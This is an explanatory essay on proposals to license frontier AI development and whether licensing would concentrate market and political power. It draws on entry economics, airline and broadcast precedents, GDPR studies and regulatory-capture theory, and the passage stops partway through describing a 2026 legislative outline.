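# AI licensing and the concentration of power

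## What an AI licence is and why critics say it concentrates power

AI licensing is a proposal to require developers of the most capable AI models to get official permission before they train a model, release it, or both. It follows the practice in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies need government consent before starting work that could cause widespread harm. The proposal became prominent in American politics in 2023, and some of the companies that would need licences backed it. Within weeks, critics argued that requiring a licence for a technology with so many uses would leave it under the control of a few companies and the officials who approve them.

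### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Like any trained model, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a developer starts with random values, runs huge amounts of data through the system, and ends with numbers that let the program write software or pass the bar exam. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 to itself and let the public use the model through a service. Meta released its Llama models as open-weight models, which means it posted the full weights online for anyone to download. Meta cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

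A statute needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "about as capable as the best". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines one as any broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had offered the same figure as an example, with misgivings. A regulator can check a computing threshold before training starts, and a developer who can pay for that much computing can probably pay for the paperwork too. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. Lowering the threshold to catch them would bring smaller developers under the rule. The choice of threshold affects the distribution of power as well as safety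 engineering, because it determines which developers have to ask permission.

### Four kinds of rule

People use "licensing" loosely, and some of the quarrel about it comes from that.

Under a training licence system, a developer may not begin a large training run until an official agrees. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed example, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company planning a run above a computing threshold would apply for a "training authorization". It would have to give the regulator the model's specifications, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof of the safety and security measures they had agreed on. The regulator would then monitor the run.

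Approval to release comes later, when a finished model exists and someone can test it. The familiar precedent is drug approval. In 1937 a liquid form of a common drug killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required firms to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. According to Salvador, the agency at first had 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, gave it 180 days and required clinical trials to test whether a drug works.

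Registration requires a developer to identify itself. The RAISE Act bars large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenues above $500 million, from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The company must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. Although the rule is worded like a licence, a company satisfies it by filing truthfully and paying, and the statement includes nothing about whether the model is safe.

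The lightest of these rules is a duty to publish safety plans, which California imposed with Senate Bill 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to the bill's digest, which CalMatters reproduces, a large developer must write, carry out and publish a framework for its frontier models. The law also calls for transparency reports, reports of serious safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed.

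New York followed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California have the same requirements for published frameworks and transparency reports.

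Neither the California nor the New York law is a licensing regime. Under a licence, a developer must wait for an official's approval. Under these laws, it can go ahead once it has published its documents and made its filings, and the state's main remedy comes afterwards. New York's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. (The drug law of 1938 was in between, since a firm could sell a drug if the FDA didn't act within 60 days.) An objection to licensing therefore doesn't necessarily apply to these laws, although a critic could reasonably worry that officials who collect filings now will later want to judge them.

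### How licensing entered the debate in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (Washington Times, 2023). When senators pressed him, he said he would create a new agency that could license any effort above a certain scale and revoke the licence, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator who chaired the hearing, praised him warmly to reporters afterwards.

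Microsoft endorsed and extended the idea later that month in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Its plan required licences for training powerful models, deploying them, and operating the data centres that run them. Data-centre operators would check their customers' identities, as banks do, and might report any use of computing large enough to suggest a major training run. Microsoft also offered to help governments set the threshold and the requirements for a licence. It had an obvious stake in these rules, because OpenAI had built GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft ran for it in Iowa. That stake does not prove bad faith, and few people outside the companies knew enough to draft such rules in 2023.

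*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly by theft, leak or imitation. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators, and ways to make companies comply. Licensing was one of several ways to do this, and they thought it justified only for the highest-risk work, where other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

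They also explained why approval at release might come too late. A thief can take the weights before release, companies use models internally for months, and some models may never go on sale. They therefore suggested that companies might need a licence to develop a model as well as one to deploy it. The argument is sensible, but a development licence also gives the licensing body a say over research.

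Critics tend to leave out that Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged their main worries early, in the paper itself. They listed the centralization of power in the licensed companies, the abuse of government power by "narrow political interests" or corrupt and authoritarian regimes, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. To counter centralization, they suggested that governments could act against abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk systems, and that smaller developers could get subsidies for the cost of compliance. To prevent capture, they suggested outside expertise, rotation of staff, and a waiting period before a regulator may work for a company it has regulated. On government abuse they mostly posed questions, such as who should hold the authority and what checks it needs. They left most of the institutional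 design undone.

In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing in a legislative outline, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates to 7 September. Congress never enacted it. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office calls for an independent oversight body to register and audit companies that build models like GPT-4 or use AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition. Licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, control of data and incident reporting. The body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the outline says are meant to prevent regulatory capture. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), published five days after the outline, backed the licensing proposal.

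Hawley shared some of the critics' fears. He had told Axios in July that AI could mean "a huge transfer of power to the biggest corporations", and that he did not want a regime only those corporations could satisfy. Industry was never united behind licensing. IBM opposed it as an obstacle to the many businesses that build on one another's AI. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a developer of open models, was wary of a line that let a handful of firms continue while shutting most others out. Altman, the best-known advocate of licensing, gradually moved away from the idea. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) judged his testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years before.

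### The opposing case

On 10 July 2023, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, published the first full case against AI licensing, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He began with a hostile review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, of the kind security engineers carry out on software, and developed it into a general argument.

If AI levels off as a useful but ordinary technology, licensing would be unnecessary and would reduce competition in a valuable market, which Howard thought people could live with. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the case licensing exists to handle, confining full access to a few organisations would create an imbalance of power that no society has reason to think it can survive. The danger from concentration grows with the same capability that makes licensing look necessary.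 A licensing board with the final say over who may build such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Howard preferred to regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and leave model development open.

In the essay, Howard urged patience partly because of a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1% chance by 2043. AI has since progressed far too quickly for anyone to rely on that forecast. The fork in his argument does not depend on the forecast, and if anything, faster progress makes the second branch more relevant.

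Howard's points, together with the risks that Anderljung and colleagues conceded, make up an argument with six premises:

1. A licensing regime reduces the number of companies that develop frontier models.
2. The companies that hold licences gain influence over the licensing body.
3. The licensing body, and the government behind it, gains power over the companies.
4. People with full access to the most capable models gain power over everyone who has only restricted access or none.
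5. A small number of developers is easier to seize, coerce or infiltrate than a large number.
6. These harms offset some or all of the safety that licensing provides.

Some of these premises can be true even if others are false. If licensing leaves the number of developers unchanged, it does not make seizing them any easier, but an official who can block a release has that power however many companies there are. Companies can also influence the regulator while the government holds power over them. For example, a company may write the testing standard and still fear the official who decides when its model can go on sale.

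The cost of training complicates the claim that licensing limits the number of developers. By Salvador's figures, the largest training runs cost about $600,000 in 2017 and over $100 million by 2024, and could cost a billion dollars in 2027. Very few organisations can spend that much, with or without a licence. Critics therefore have to show that licensing reduces the number of developers further, or keeps it low after costs fall.

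The argument depends most on its last premise, which is also the hardest to test because it compares two things nobody has measured on a common scale. The weak form of the premise is that concentration cancels some of the benefit of licensing, which is close to what Anderljung and colleagues already accepted. The strong form is that licensing leaves the world no safer or even less safe. Howard leaned towards the strong form, arguing that a public without access to the best models cannot defend itself.

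### Market concentration and political control

"Concentration of power" here refers to both market concentration and political control. Market concentration means that a few companies account for most of an industry's output or capability. Political control means that a government can direct what AI companies build, release or allow their models to output.

A licence can concentrate the market without giving officials much power over companies, and it can also give officials that power without concentrating the market. If a licence had fixed, published criteria but required a very expensive set of tests, small developers would drop out and the market would concentrate, but officials would have little room to favour or punish anyone. If a licence were cheap but an official could refuse it for reasons of "national interest", dozens of companies could afford to apply, and all of them would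 have cause to keep that official happy. A government may not need a statute to gain this kind of power, as the informal approvals of 2026 in the United States suggest.

Market concentration and political control also call for different evidence. Market shares and the number of new entrants help show how concentrated the market is. Judging political control requires knowing what officials refused, what they asked for in return for consent, and whether a court could overrule them. The remedies differ too. A subsidy for small applicants does nothing to restrain a vindictive official, and a right of appeal does little for a start-up that cannot afford the tests. A remedy for one problem may even worsen the other. A market of many small developers is healthier by the usual measures of competition, but it may be easier for officials to control, because a small company waiting on its only licence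 probably can't afford to take the government to court, while a rich one can.

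## How a licence requirement can reduce the number of AI developers

A licence requirement can reduce the number of AI developers even if the licensing body never refuses an application. Some companies will decide not to apply because of the cost, the wait and the risk of failure. Others will find that the standard assumes a way of working that differs from their own. Training costs already keep most organisations from developing frontier models, so the relevant figure is how many more a licence requirement would keep out.

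### What puts off a new developer

The most obvious deterrent is the fixed cost of compliance. An applicant has to pay for safety tests, security, lawyers and staff to deal with the regulator, and much of this costs the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the commentator Erick Erickson complains that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit and a startup cannot. In *Certified Safe*, which favours approval regulation, Salvador adds that companies with many products before a regulator tend to get quicker approvals and face a lighter burden of proof. He thinks subsidies and extra help from the regulator can fix this, perhaps with money from applicants' fees. That seems right for the cost of paperwork and tests, but a subsidy can't undo the delay while a company waits for approval.

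Delay hurts a newcomer more than an established company. The established company can sell its current model while officials review the next one. A newcomer with a single model earns nothing during the review but still has to pay its researchers and rent its chips. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs in disease categories where FDA reviews took longer. AI models go out of date much faster than drugs do. If open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as Erickson says, a review lasting the 180 days that Congress gave the FDA in 1962 would be longer than that lead.

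Investors also have to guess what the regulator will demand. Suppose a model costs $160 million to build and would earn $200 million. A one-in-four chance that officials refuse it cuts the expected revenue to $150 million, and a careful investor won't fund it. An aircraft manufacturer can reduce this risk by reading the rules, which run to thousands of specific conditions for large passenger planes. Nobody can yet write such a list for frontier AI, and *Certified Safe* describes this as perhaps the most threatening problem for the whole approach. A company that seeks approval at release has already spent its money, while one that needs a training licence gets an answer before its largest expenses. The training licence is more intrusive, but it puts less of investors' money at risk, provided officials don't reopen the question at release.

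The standards for a licence can also put later applicants at a disadvantage, even if no established company lobbies for this. In Salvador's scheme, the regulator and the applicant draw up a model's requirements together, and the regulator could ask its more trusted developers to supply automated tests. This would make sense for an agency short of experts, but a later applicant that trains its models in an unusual way would have to pass tests designed for another developer's system.

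In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, suggests avoiding this problem by setting standards for a product's effects rather than its design. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the signal but didn't dictate how to build the toy. Such standards would help a developer with an unusual method. They would help an open-weight developer less, because the effects of an open-weight model include whatever other people do with it after downloading it. And if a licence requires a company to guard its weights against theft, a developer that posts its weights online can't comply, however much it spends.

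### The arithmetic of entry

Economists have a simple model of how fixed costs limit the number of firms in a market. It builds on work that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. As Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, sets it out, a large number of potential entrants first decide whether to pay a fixed cost, and those that pay it then compete by choosing how much to produce. The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* work through a stripped-down version, with identical firms, identical products and no cost per unit. The price p falls as total output X rises:

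p = 1 − X/S

Here S is the size of the market. A firm that produces x units takes in x(1 − X/S). It expands until one more unit would add nothing to its revenue, which happens when 1 − X/S − x/S = 0. With n identical firms, X equals nx, so each firm produces S/(n+1), the price is 1/(n+1), and each firm earns S/(n+1)² before paying its fixed cost. As the number of firms grows, each has fewer customers and the price falls, so profit per firm drops quickly.

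Firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the fixed cost F. Entry therefore stops at

n = √(S/F) − 1

rounded down to a whole number. The table gives the results for a market of size 400.

| Fixed cost per firm (F) | Number of firms (n) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 17 | 3 | 0.25 |

Suppose a licence adds 1 to every firm's fixed cost, F. In the cheap industry, F rises from 1 to 2 and six of the 19 firms leave. In the expensive industry, F rises from 15 to 16 and all four firms stay. The effect depends on how large the licence cost is compared with what a firm already has to spend. But at a fixed cost of 16 the four firms exactly break even, so even a small further increase would remove one of them, or a quarter of the industry.

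Frontier AI looks like the industry with high fixed costs. A licence that costs $5 million (an invented figure) would raise the fixed cost of a developer spending $150 million on training by about 3%, and n+1 in the model would fall by less than 2%. For a developer spending $1 million, the same licence would multiply the fixed cost by six, and n+1 would fall by nearly 60%. So a licence that companies receive automatically after paying a fixed price probably wouldn't remove many frontier developers, because computing costs have already excluded the developers it would have removed.

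The same rule could cover both kinds of developer a few years apart. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the 10²⁶-operation threshold will fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. If officials lower the computing threshold as costs fall, they will be charging $5 million to developers with $1 million projects. If they raise it to track the most advanced models, the licence will remain a minor expense for a few very large companies, but models that once seemed dangerous enough to license will no longer need one. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* makes the same point with an older example, the 44-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard between 2012 and 2019.

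Delay affects the number of firms differently from a fee. Suppose a model earns money for a year before a foreign rival outside the licensing system releases something better, and a review takes up three months of that year. Every licensed firm loses a quarter of its revenue, which has the same effect as shrinking the market from 400 to 300. The number of firms falls from 19 to 16 if the fixed cost is 1, and from 4 to 3 if it is 16. High computing costs don't prevent the fall, because the delay takes the same share of revenue whatever the model cost.

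Product liability, which Erickson contrasts with audits, can also reduce the number of firms. It spares a small company a big bill up front, but it can add to the cost of each unit, which Polo's version of the model includes. If liability adds a cost per unit equal to a tenth of the highest price anyone would pay, the 19 firms fall to 17 and the four fall to three. Liability burdens cheap projects less than an audit does, but it can burden expensive ones more.

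Officials can also limit the number of licences. A market of 400 with a fixed cost of 1 has room for 19 firms. If the licensing body issues only five licences, each holder earns about 11 and pays 1, so a licence is worth about 10, and the holders will want to protect that. Where the fixed cost is 16, a limit of two licences cuts the industry from four firms to two and leaves each holder earning about 44. Computing costs make a fee matter less, but they probably strengthen an official's power to refuse a licence, since each refusal removes a larger share of the industry.

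Having fewer firms can sometimes be better for the economy. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that too many firms tend to enter a market where they have set-up costs and sell the same product. Part of a newcomer's profit comes from customers it takes from other firms. Society gains nothing from that part but still bears another set-up cost. *Static Models of Oligopoly* gives an example in which seven firms enter and a planner who cared only about total economic benefit would want three. In the market of 400 with a fixed cost of 1, the planner would choose six. This counts somewhat in favour of licensing, since it is wasteful for a dozen companies to train near-identical models at enormous expense. But the calculation covers only prices, output and set-up costs. It leaves out the value of variety and of power being widely spread, which is what critics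 of licensing mostly care about.

### Airlines and the airwaves

American aviation is the clearest case of a licensor keeping newcomers out. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed federal permission to fly a route between states, for most of that time from the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). At the start, 16 big airlines, called trunk carriers, flew the main routes. According to FindLaw, six had gone by 1978, no new trunk carrier had been allowed in, and the remaining ten held 90% of the market.

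Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, a history page for enthusiasts, counts more than 75 airlines that applied for trunk routes after 1950, all without success. The encyclopedia article *Trunk carrier* says that the CAB authorised no airline to compete with the trunks on equal terms "until shortly before deregulation", which implies some loosening at the end. The board also admitted newcomers that stayed off the main routes, contrary to the usual claim that it never let anyone in. The companion article *Local service carrier* recounts that it licensed new airlines for small towns after receiving 435 applications by January 1944. The board doubted that the trunks could serve those places cheaply.

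Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, put the airline industry's growth at 12.7% a year from 1946 to 1974, or about 28-fold overall. In the entry model, that much growth would take an industry from 16 firms to nearly 90 if fixed costs stayed the same. Fixed costs rose, because jets cost far more than propeller planes, so 90 is not a serious estimate of how many trunk carriers there would have been. But costs would have had to rise a great deal to explain by themselves why a market that grew 28-fold ended up with fewer firms. Jordan also saw considerable evidence that regulation let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100% more than they could have without it.

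The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) kept new airlines out of the American market because it could decide that the market had enough airlines already. Airlines also needed safety approval, and when Congress ended the economic controls, the safety rules stayed. Many new airlines started up anyway, so a demanding safety regime did not prevent entry. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft is the model for Salvador's proposal, and an AI licensing body that judged only safety would resemble the FAA. If the law let that body consider whether the country needed another frontier developer, or whether another one would intensify a dangerous race, it would have the CAB's power to keep newcomers out.

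Wheeler draws on his experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, from television stations to amateur radio. Writing for Brookings, he describes the commercial licences as anti-competitive because only those chosen could take part, bad for innovation because licence holders had little competition, and profitable for those who held them. Broadcast licences originally came with duties to promote diversity and fairness, but over time the industry got these weakened or removed. Wheeler's judgement carries weight because he ran the system, but he gives no figures on entry or prices to check it against.

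Spectrum is also an imperfect comparison, as Wheeler acknowledges, because companies can train AI models at the same time without interfering with each other. Two stations on one frequency drown each other out, so spectrum licensing has to limit the number of users. AI licensing limits the number of developers only if a legislature or an official adds a cap.

### A compliance cost without a licence

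The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a useful contrast because it doesn't require companies to get permission before handling personal data. They have to follow costly rules and risk a fine of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue if they break them. Any effect on the number of firms therefore comes from cost and legal risk alone.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services during 2018. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep big suppliers than small ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. A site that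 shares data with a supplier shares some of its legal risk, so a well-known supplier may look safer. Businesses choosing between AI models might likewise prefer a developer whose licence seems unlikely to be revoked.

By the end of 2018 both effects had disappeared in the market as a whole, but concentration in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% higher than before the law. Perhaps compliance costs hurt small firms only until everyone learns the rules. Or perhaps sites went back to their old suppliers because nobody punished them, as European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The persistence in advertising fits the second explanation better. The market was also growing before the law took effect, which could hide a lasting change. An AI licence would be harder to ignore than the GDPR was in 2018, so the rebound is only mildly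 reassuring.

The effect on mobile apps was much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, so the loss was not limited to apps that nobody wanted. Developers can't tell in advance which of their ideas will succeed, so higher costs stop good ideas as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the lower rate of entry reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

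They also surveyed 650 German app developers. Of these, 85% complained of administrative burdens, 48% of extra costs and 36% of not understanding the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. These answers probably understate the problem, since the survey missed developers who had given up altogether.

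An app is cheap to make, so a few thousand euros of legal advice can be a large part of its total cost. The app market therefore resembles the industry with 19 firms, and a drop in entry by almost half is about what one would expect. The result suggests that licensing rules could deter small AI developers if the rules apply to them, including those who adapt existing models for narrow uses. It is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that can raise a billion dollars for a training run.

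### When approval makes a market larger

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, argues that requiring approval can create demand as well as impose a burden. Patients can't judge a new drug for themselves, and many would avoid it without some assurance. In *Confidence Games* (2010), he even says that regulation in some sense makes such markets possible.

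Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model this idea mathematically. A firm has a product of uncertain quality. It can submit the product for approval, withdraw it, or pay for a test, up to two times. The regulator sets a somewhat higher quality standard than the firm's own. In a simplified example, what is known about the product amounts to four successes in ten trials, an estimate of 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. The firm would sell the product as it is, but to get approval it has to run a test. One success brings the record to five out of eleven, or 0.45, which is enough to pass. A weaker product that starts at three out of ten needs two successes in a row. Without the regulator, the firm would have no reason to pay for these tests.

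Buyers learn from the tests even if the regulator barely improves the average quality of what reaches the market. Better-informed buyers are more willing to try a new product, and they switch sooner to a better one. Carpenter and colleagues show that this holds even for buyers who don't mind risk. In support, they cite research by Marc Law, who found that Americans bought more of the foods that states regulated. They acknowledge that their model can't show how many firms would survive, because its regulatory part contains a single firm and leaves out some of the costs of approval.

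In the entry model, approval raises the fixed cost F and, if Carpenter is right, also the market size S. Since the number of firms depends on S divided by F, a licence increases the number only if it raises S proportionally more than F. In the cheap industry, where the licence doubles the fixed cost, the market would have to double just to keep 19 firms. In the expensive one, where the fixed cost rises from 15 to 16, market growth of about 7% would be enough to offset the increase. The argument about trust is therefore most plausible at the frontier, where a licence is cheap compared with training. It is unclear how much extra trust a licence would bring, since many people and businesses already use AI without one. Hospitals, banks and government offices are the most likely to want official assurance before they buy more.

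Approval might help unknown developers in particular. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study by Law and Mindy Marks which found that licensing benefited minority workers in some professions, because a licence was a better guide to quality than customers' prejudices. A licence could similarly help a new AI company with no reputation attract customers, while OpenAI hardly needs one for that purpose.

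But Carpenter's research on drug approval also shows how newcomers can lose out. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) found that the later a drug enters its market, the longer the FDA takes to review it. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with an extra 3.6 months of waiting. The evidence counts against the theory that established companies had captured the agency, and fits better with pressure from patients, who push harder for the first treatment of a disease than for the fifth. The pattern seems to have grown stronger after Congress tightened drug approval in 1962. The same kind of public pressure could lead an AI regulator to favour early companies, even without corruption or lobbying. The first model that can do something valuable would have many more eager supporters than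 a rival's version a year later.

### How concentrated frontier AI already is

In late 2026 the United States had no statute requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model, and only a handful of companies were building the best ones. Erickson, in a column in The Alpena News, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the two dominant firms. Google belongs in the same group, since its strongest models compete closely with theirs.

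Erickson names Meta as the competitor with most to lose from licensing and says that its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That figure comes from an opinion column and deserves some caution, but the gap is months rather than years. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers and were also some months behind the best closed ones. How concentrated the industry looks therefore depends on which models one counts. Only three companies are at the very front, but customers have considerably more choice for the many uses where a model as good as last summer's best would do.

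He also writes that the gap will close by itself unless the government keeps it open, but that doesn't follow from a four-month lag. A developer that copies each advance four months later can stay four months behind indefinitely. Whether it catches up depends on who can pay for the next advance.

Computing is the largest part of that expense. *Certified Safe* reports that the computing used to train leading models grew more than fourfold per year after 2017, while investment in training doubled every nine months. A single data-centre chip cost about $30,000 at its release in 2024, and a large training run uses many thousands of them. The report cites a forecast that one frontier model will cost $10 billion by 2032. Better algorithms and cheaper chips make it less expensive to match an old model, but leading developers spend the savings on a stronger new one, so the cost of staying at the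 front keeps rising.

This last point is a weakness of the simple entry model, in which the fixed cost is given. AI companies choose how much to spend on training, and each has to keep up with the others to hold its customers. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost, and Polo discusses it as a cause of persistent concentration. If a larger market leads every company to spend more on its next model, S and F rise together and growth makes no room for additional firms. This would explain why so few companies lead an industry with such high demand, and it would mean that abolishing every regulation wouldn't bring in dozens of frontier developers.

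New companies can still enter the market if investors believe in them. Elon Musk's xAI reached a valuation of $24 billion by May 2024, roughly a year after it started. Anthropic became one of the leading developers even though, according to Erickson, it lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. Both companies depended on investors willing to spend heavily for profits that might come much later. Such investors can easily afford a licensing fee, but the risk that an official will refuse the licence after the money is spent could deter them.

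A licence requirement would therefore probably most affect developers just behind the leaders, especially those that publish their model weights. These developers are the leaders' closest competitors, but they earn less from each model, and those that publish weights may be unable to meet a security standard written for closed models. If the requirement forced them out, customers of the top three companies would lose their main alternative, even if those three companies did not change.

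## How licensed companies can come to shape the licensing body

A licence that keeps competitors out is worth money, so the companies that hold one will want to influence how the licensing body works. If they gain enough influence, the result is regulatory capture. Some critics of AI licensing consider capture almost certain, while Anderljung and colleagues treated it as a risk that careful design could reduce. Both views draw heavily on a 1971 economics paper.

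### Stigler's theory

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, fix its prices or keep out new competitors, and the industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and a licence is the most direct way to do it.

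The public usually loses this contest because its losses are spread thinly. Suppose a licensing rule raises three companies' profits by a total of $1 billion and costs 200 million customers $10 each. The customers lose twice what the companies gain. But each company has over $300 million at stake and can sensibly spend tens of millions on lawyers and lobbyists, while few customers will read a bill to save $10. Customers could organise, but each would rather let someone else do the work.

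Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them and where rail freight travelled long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect of officials serving the public interest, so organised interests explained only part of the pattern.

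*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that capture can happen without corruption. Honest officials can come to share the industry's view because they hear it most often and from the best-informed people.

The theory doesn't predict which side would win on AI licensing, because both have concentrated interests. A few frontier developers might gain from licensing. Chip makers, venture investors and developers of open-weight models might lose from it, and each has much more at stake than a member of the public who stands to lose $10.

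### How companies could influence an AI regulator

Frontier AI meets all three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make regulatory capture more likely: rapid technical change, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies.

Licensed companies probably influence the licensing body most by knowing more about AI systems than it does. Suppose the body has to decide how much help a model may give with a biological weapon before it is too much. It needs tests, and the companies have more experience of running them than almost anyone else. Each company will tend to recommend the tests it already uses, which its models may well pass. An official who accepts those tests has done nothing improper and may have no better option. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies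 to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. He thinks the companies shouldn't write their own rules but accepts that regulators will need their technical advice.

Using private testers only shifts the problem to the testers. Lorica describes how, before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top ratings. An AI testing firm that depends on three or four customers would be in a similar position.

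People also move between the companies and the government. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move suggests wrongdoing, and an agency that refused to hire from the industry would have few people able to interpret a test result. But an official who hopes to work for a frontier company, probably at much higher pay, has a reason not to annoy it.

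Companies can influence which questions officials consider, a practice political scientists call agenda-setting. They also lobby on the details of the rules. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives the example of a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules on high-risk, general-purpose AI narrowly. The white paper became public in 2023, the same year Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

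Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and counted how many mentioned each way the industry influences policy.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
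| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. This differs from the usual complaint about licensing, that big companies want strict rules. The study's interviews record what well-placed people notice, and 17 interviews can't establish how often a channel changes a decision.

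Evidence from other industries suggests that lobbying influences agencies. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes that agencies then made. It found that final rules moved towards what business commenters had asked for, and it found no similar movement towards other groups. Businesses may write better-informed comments, in which case some of this influence improves the rules. A study of this kind can't easily separate good advice from undue influence.

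### What Amodei proposed in November 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay calling for slower AI development. On 30 November he followed it with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Some come much closer to licensing than others.

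Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, but they wouldn't need a licence. This would extend the duties in California and New York, which don't require a licence either, to models the public never sees.

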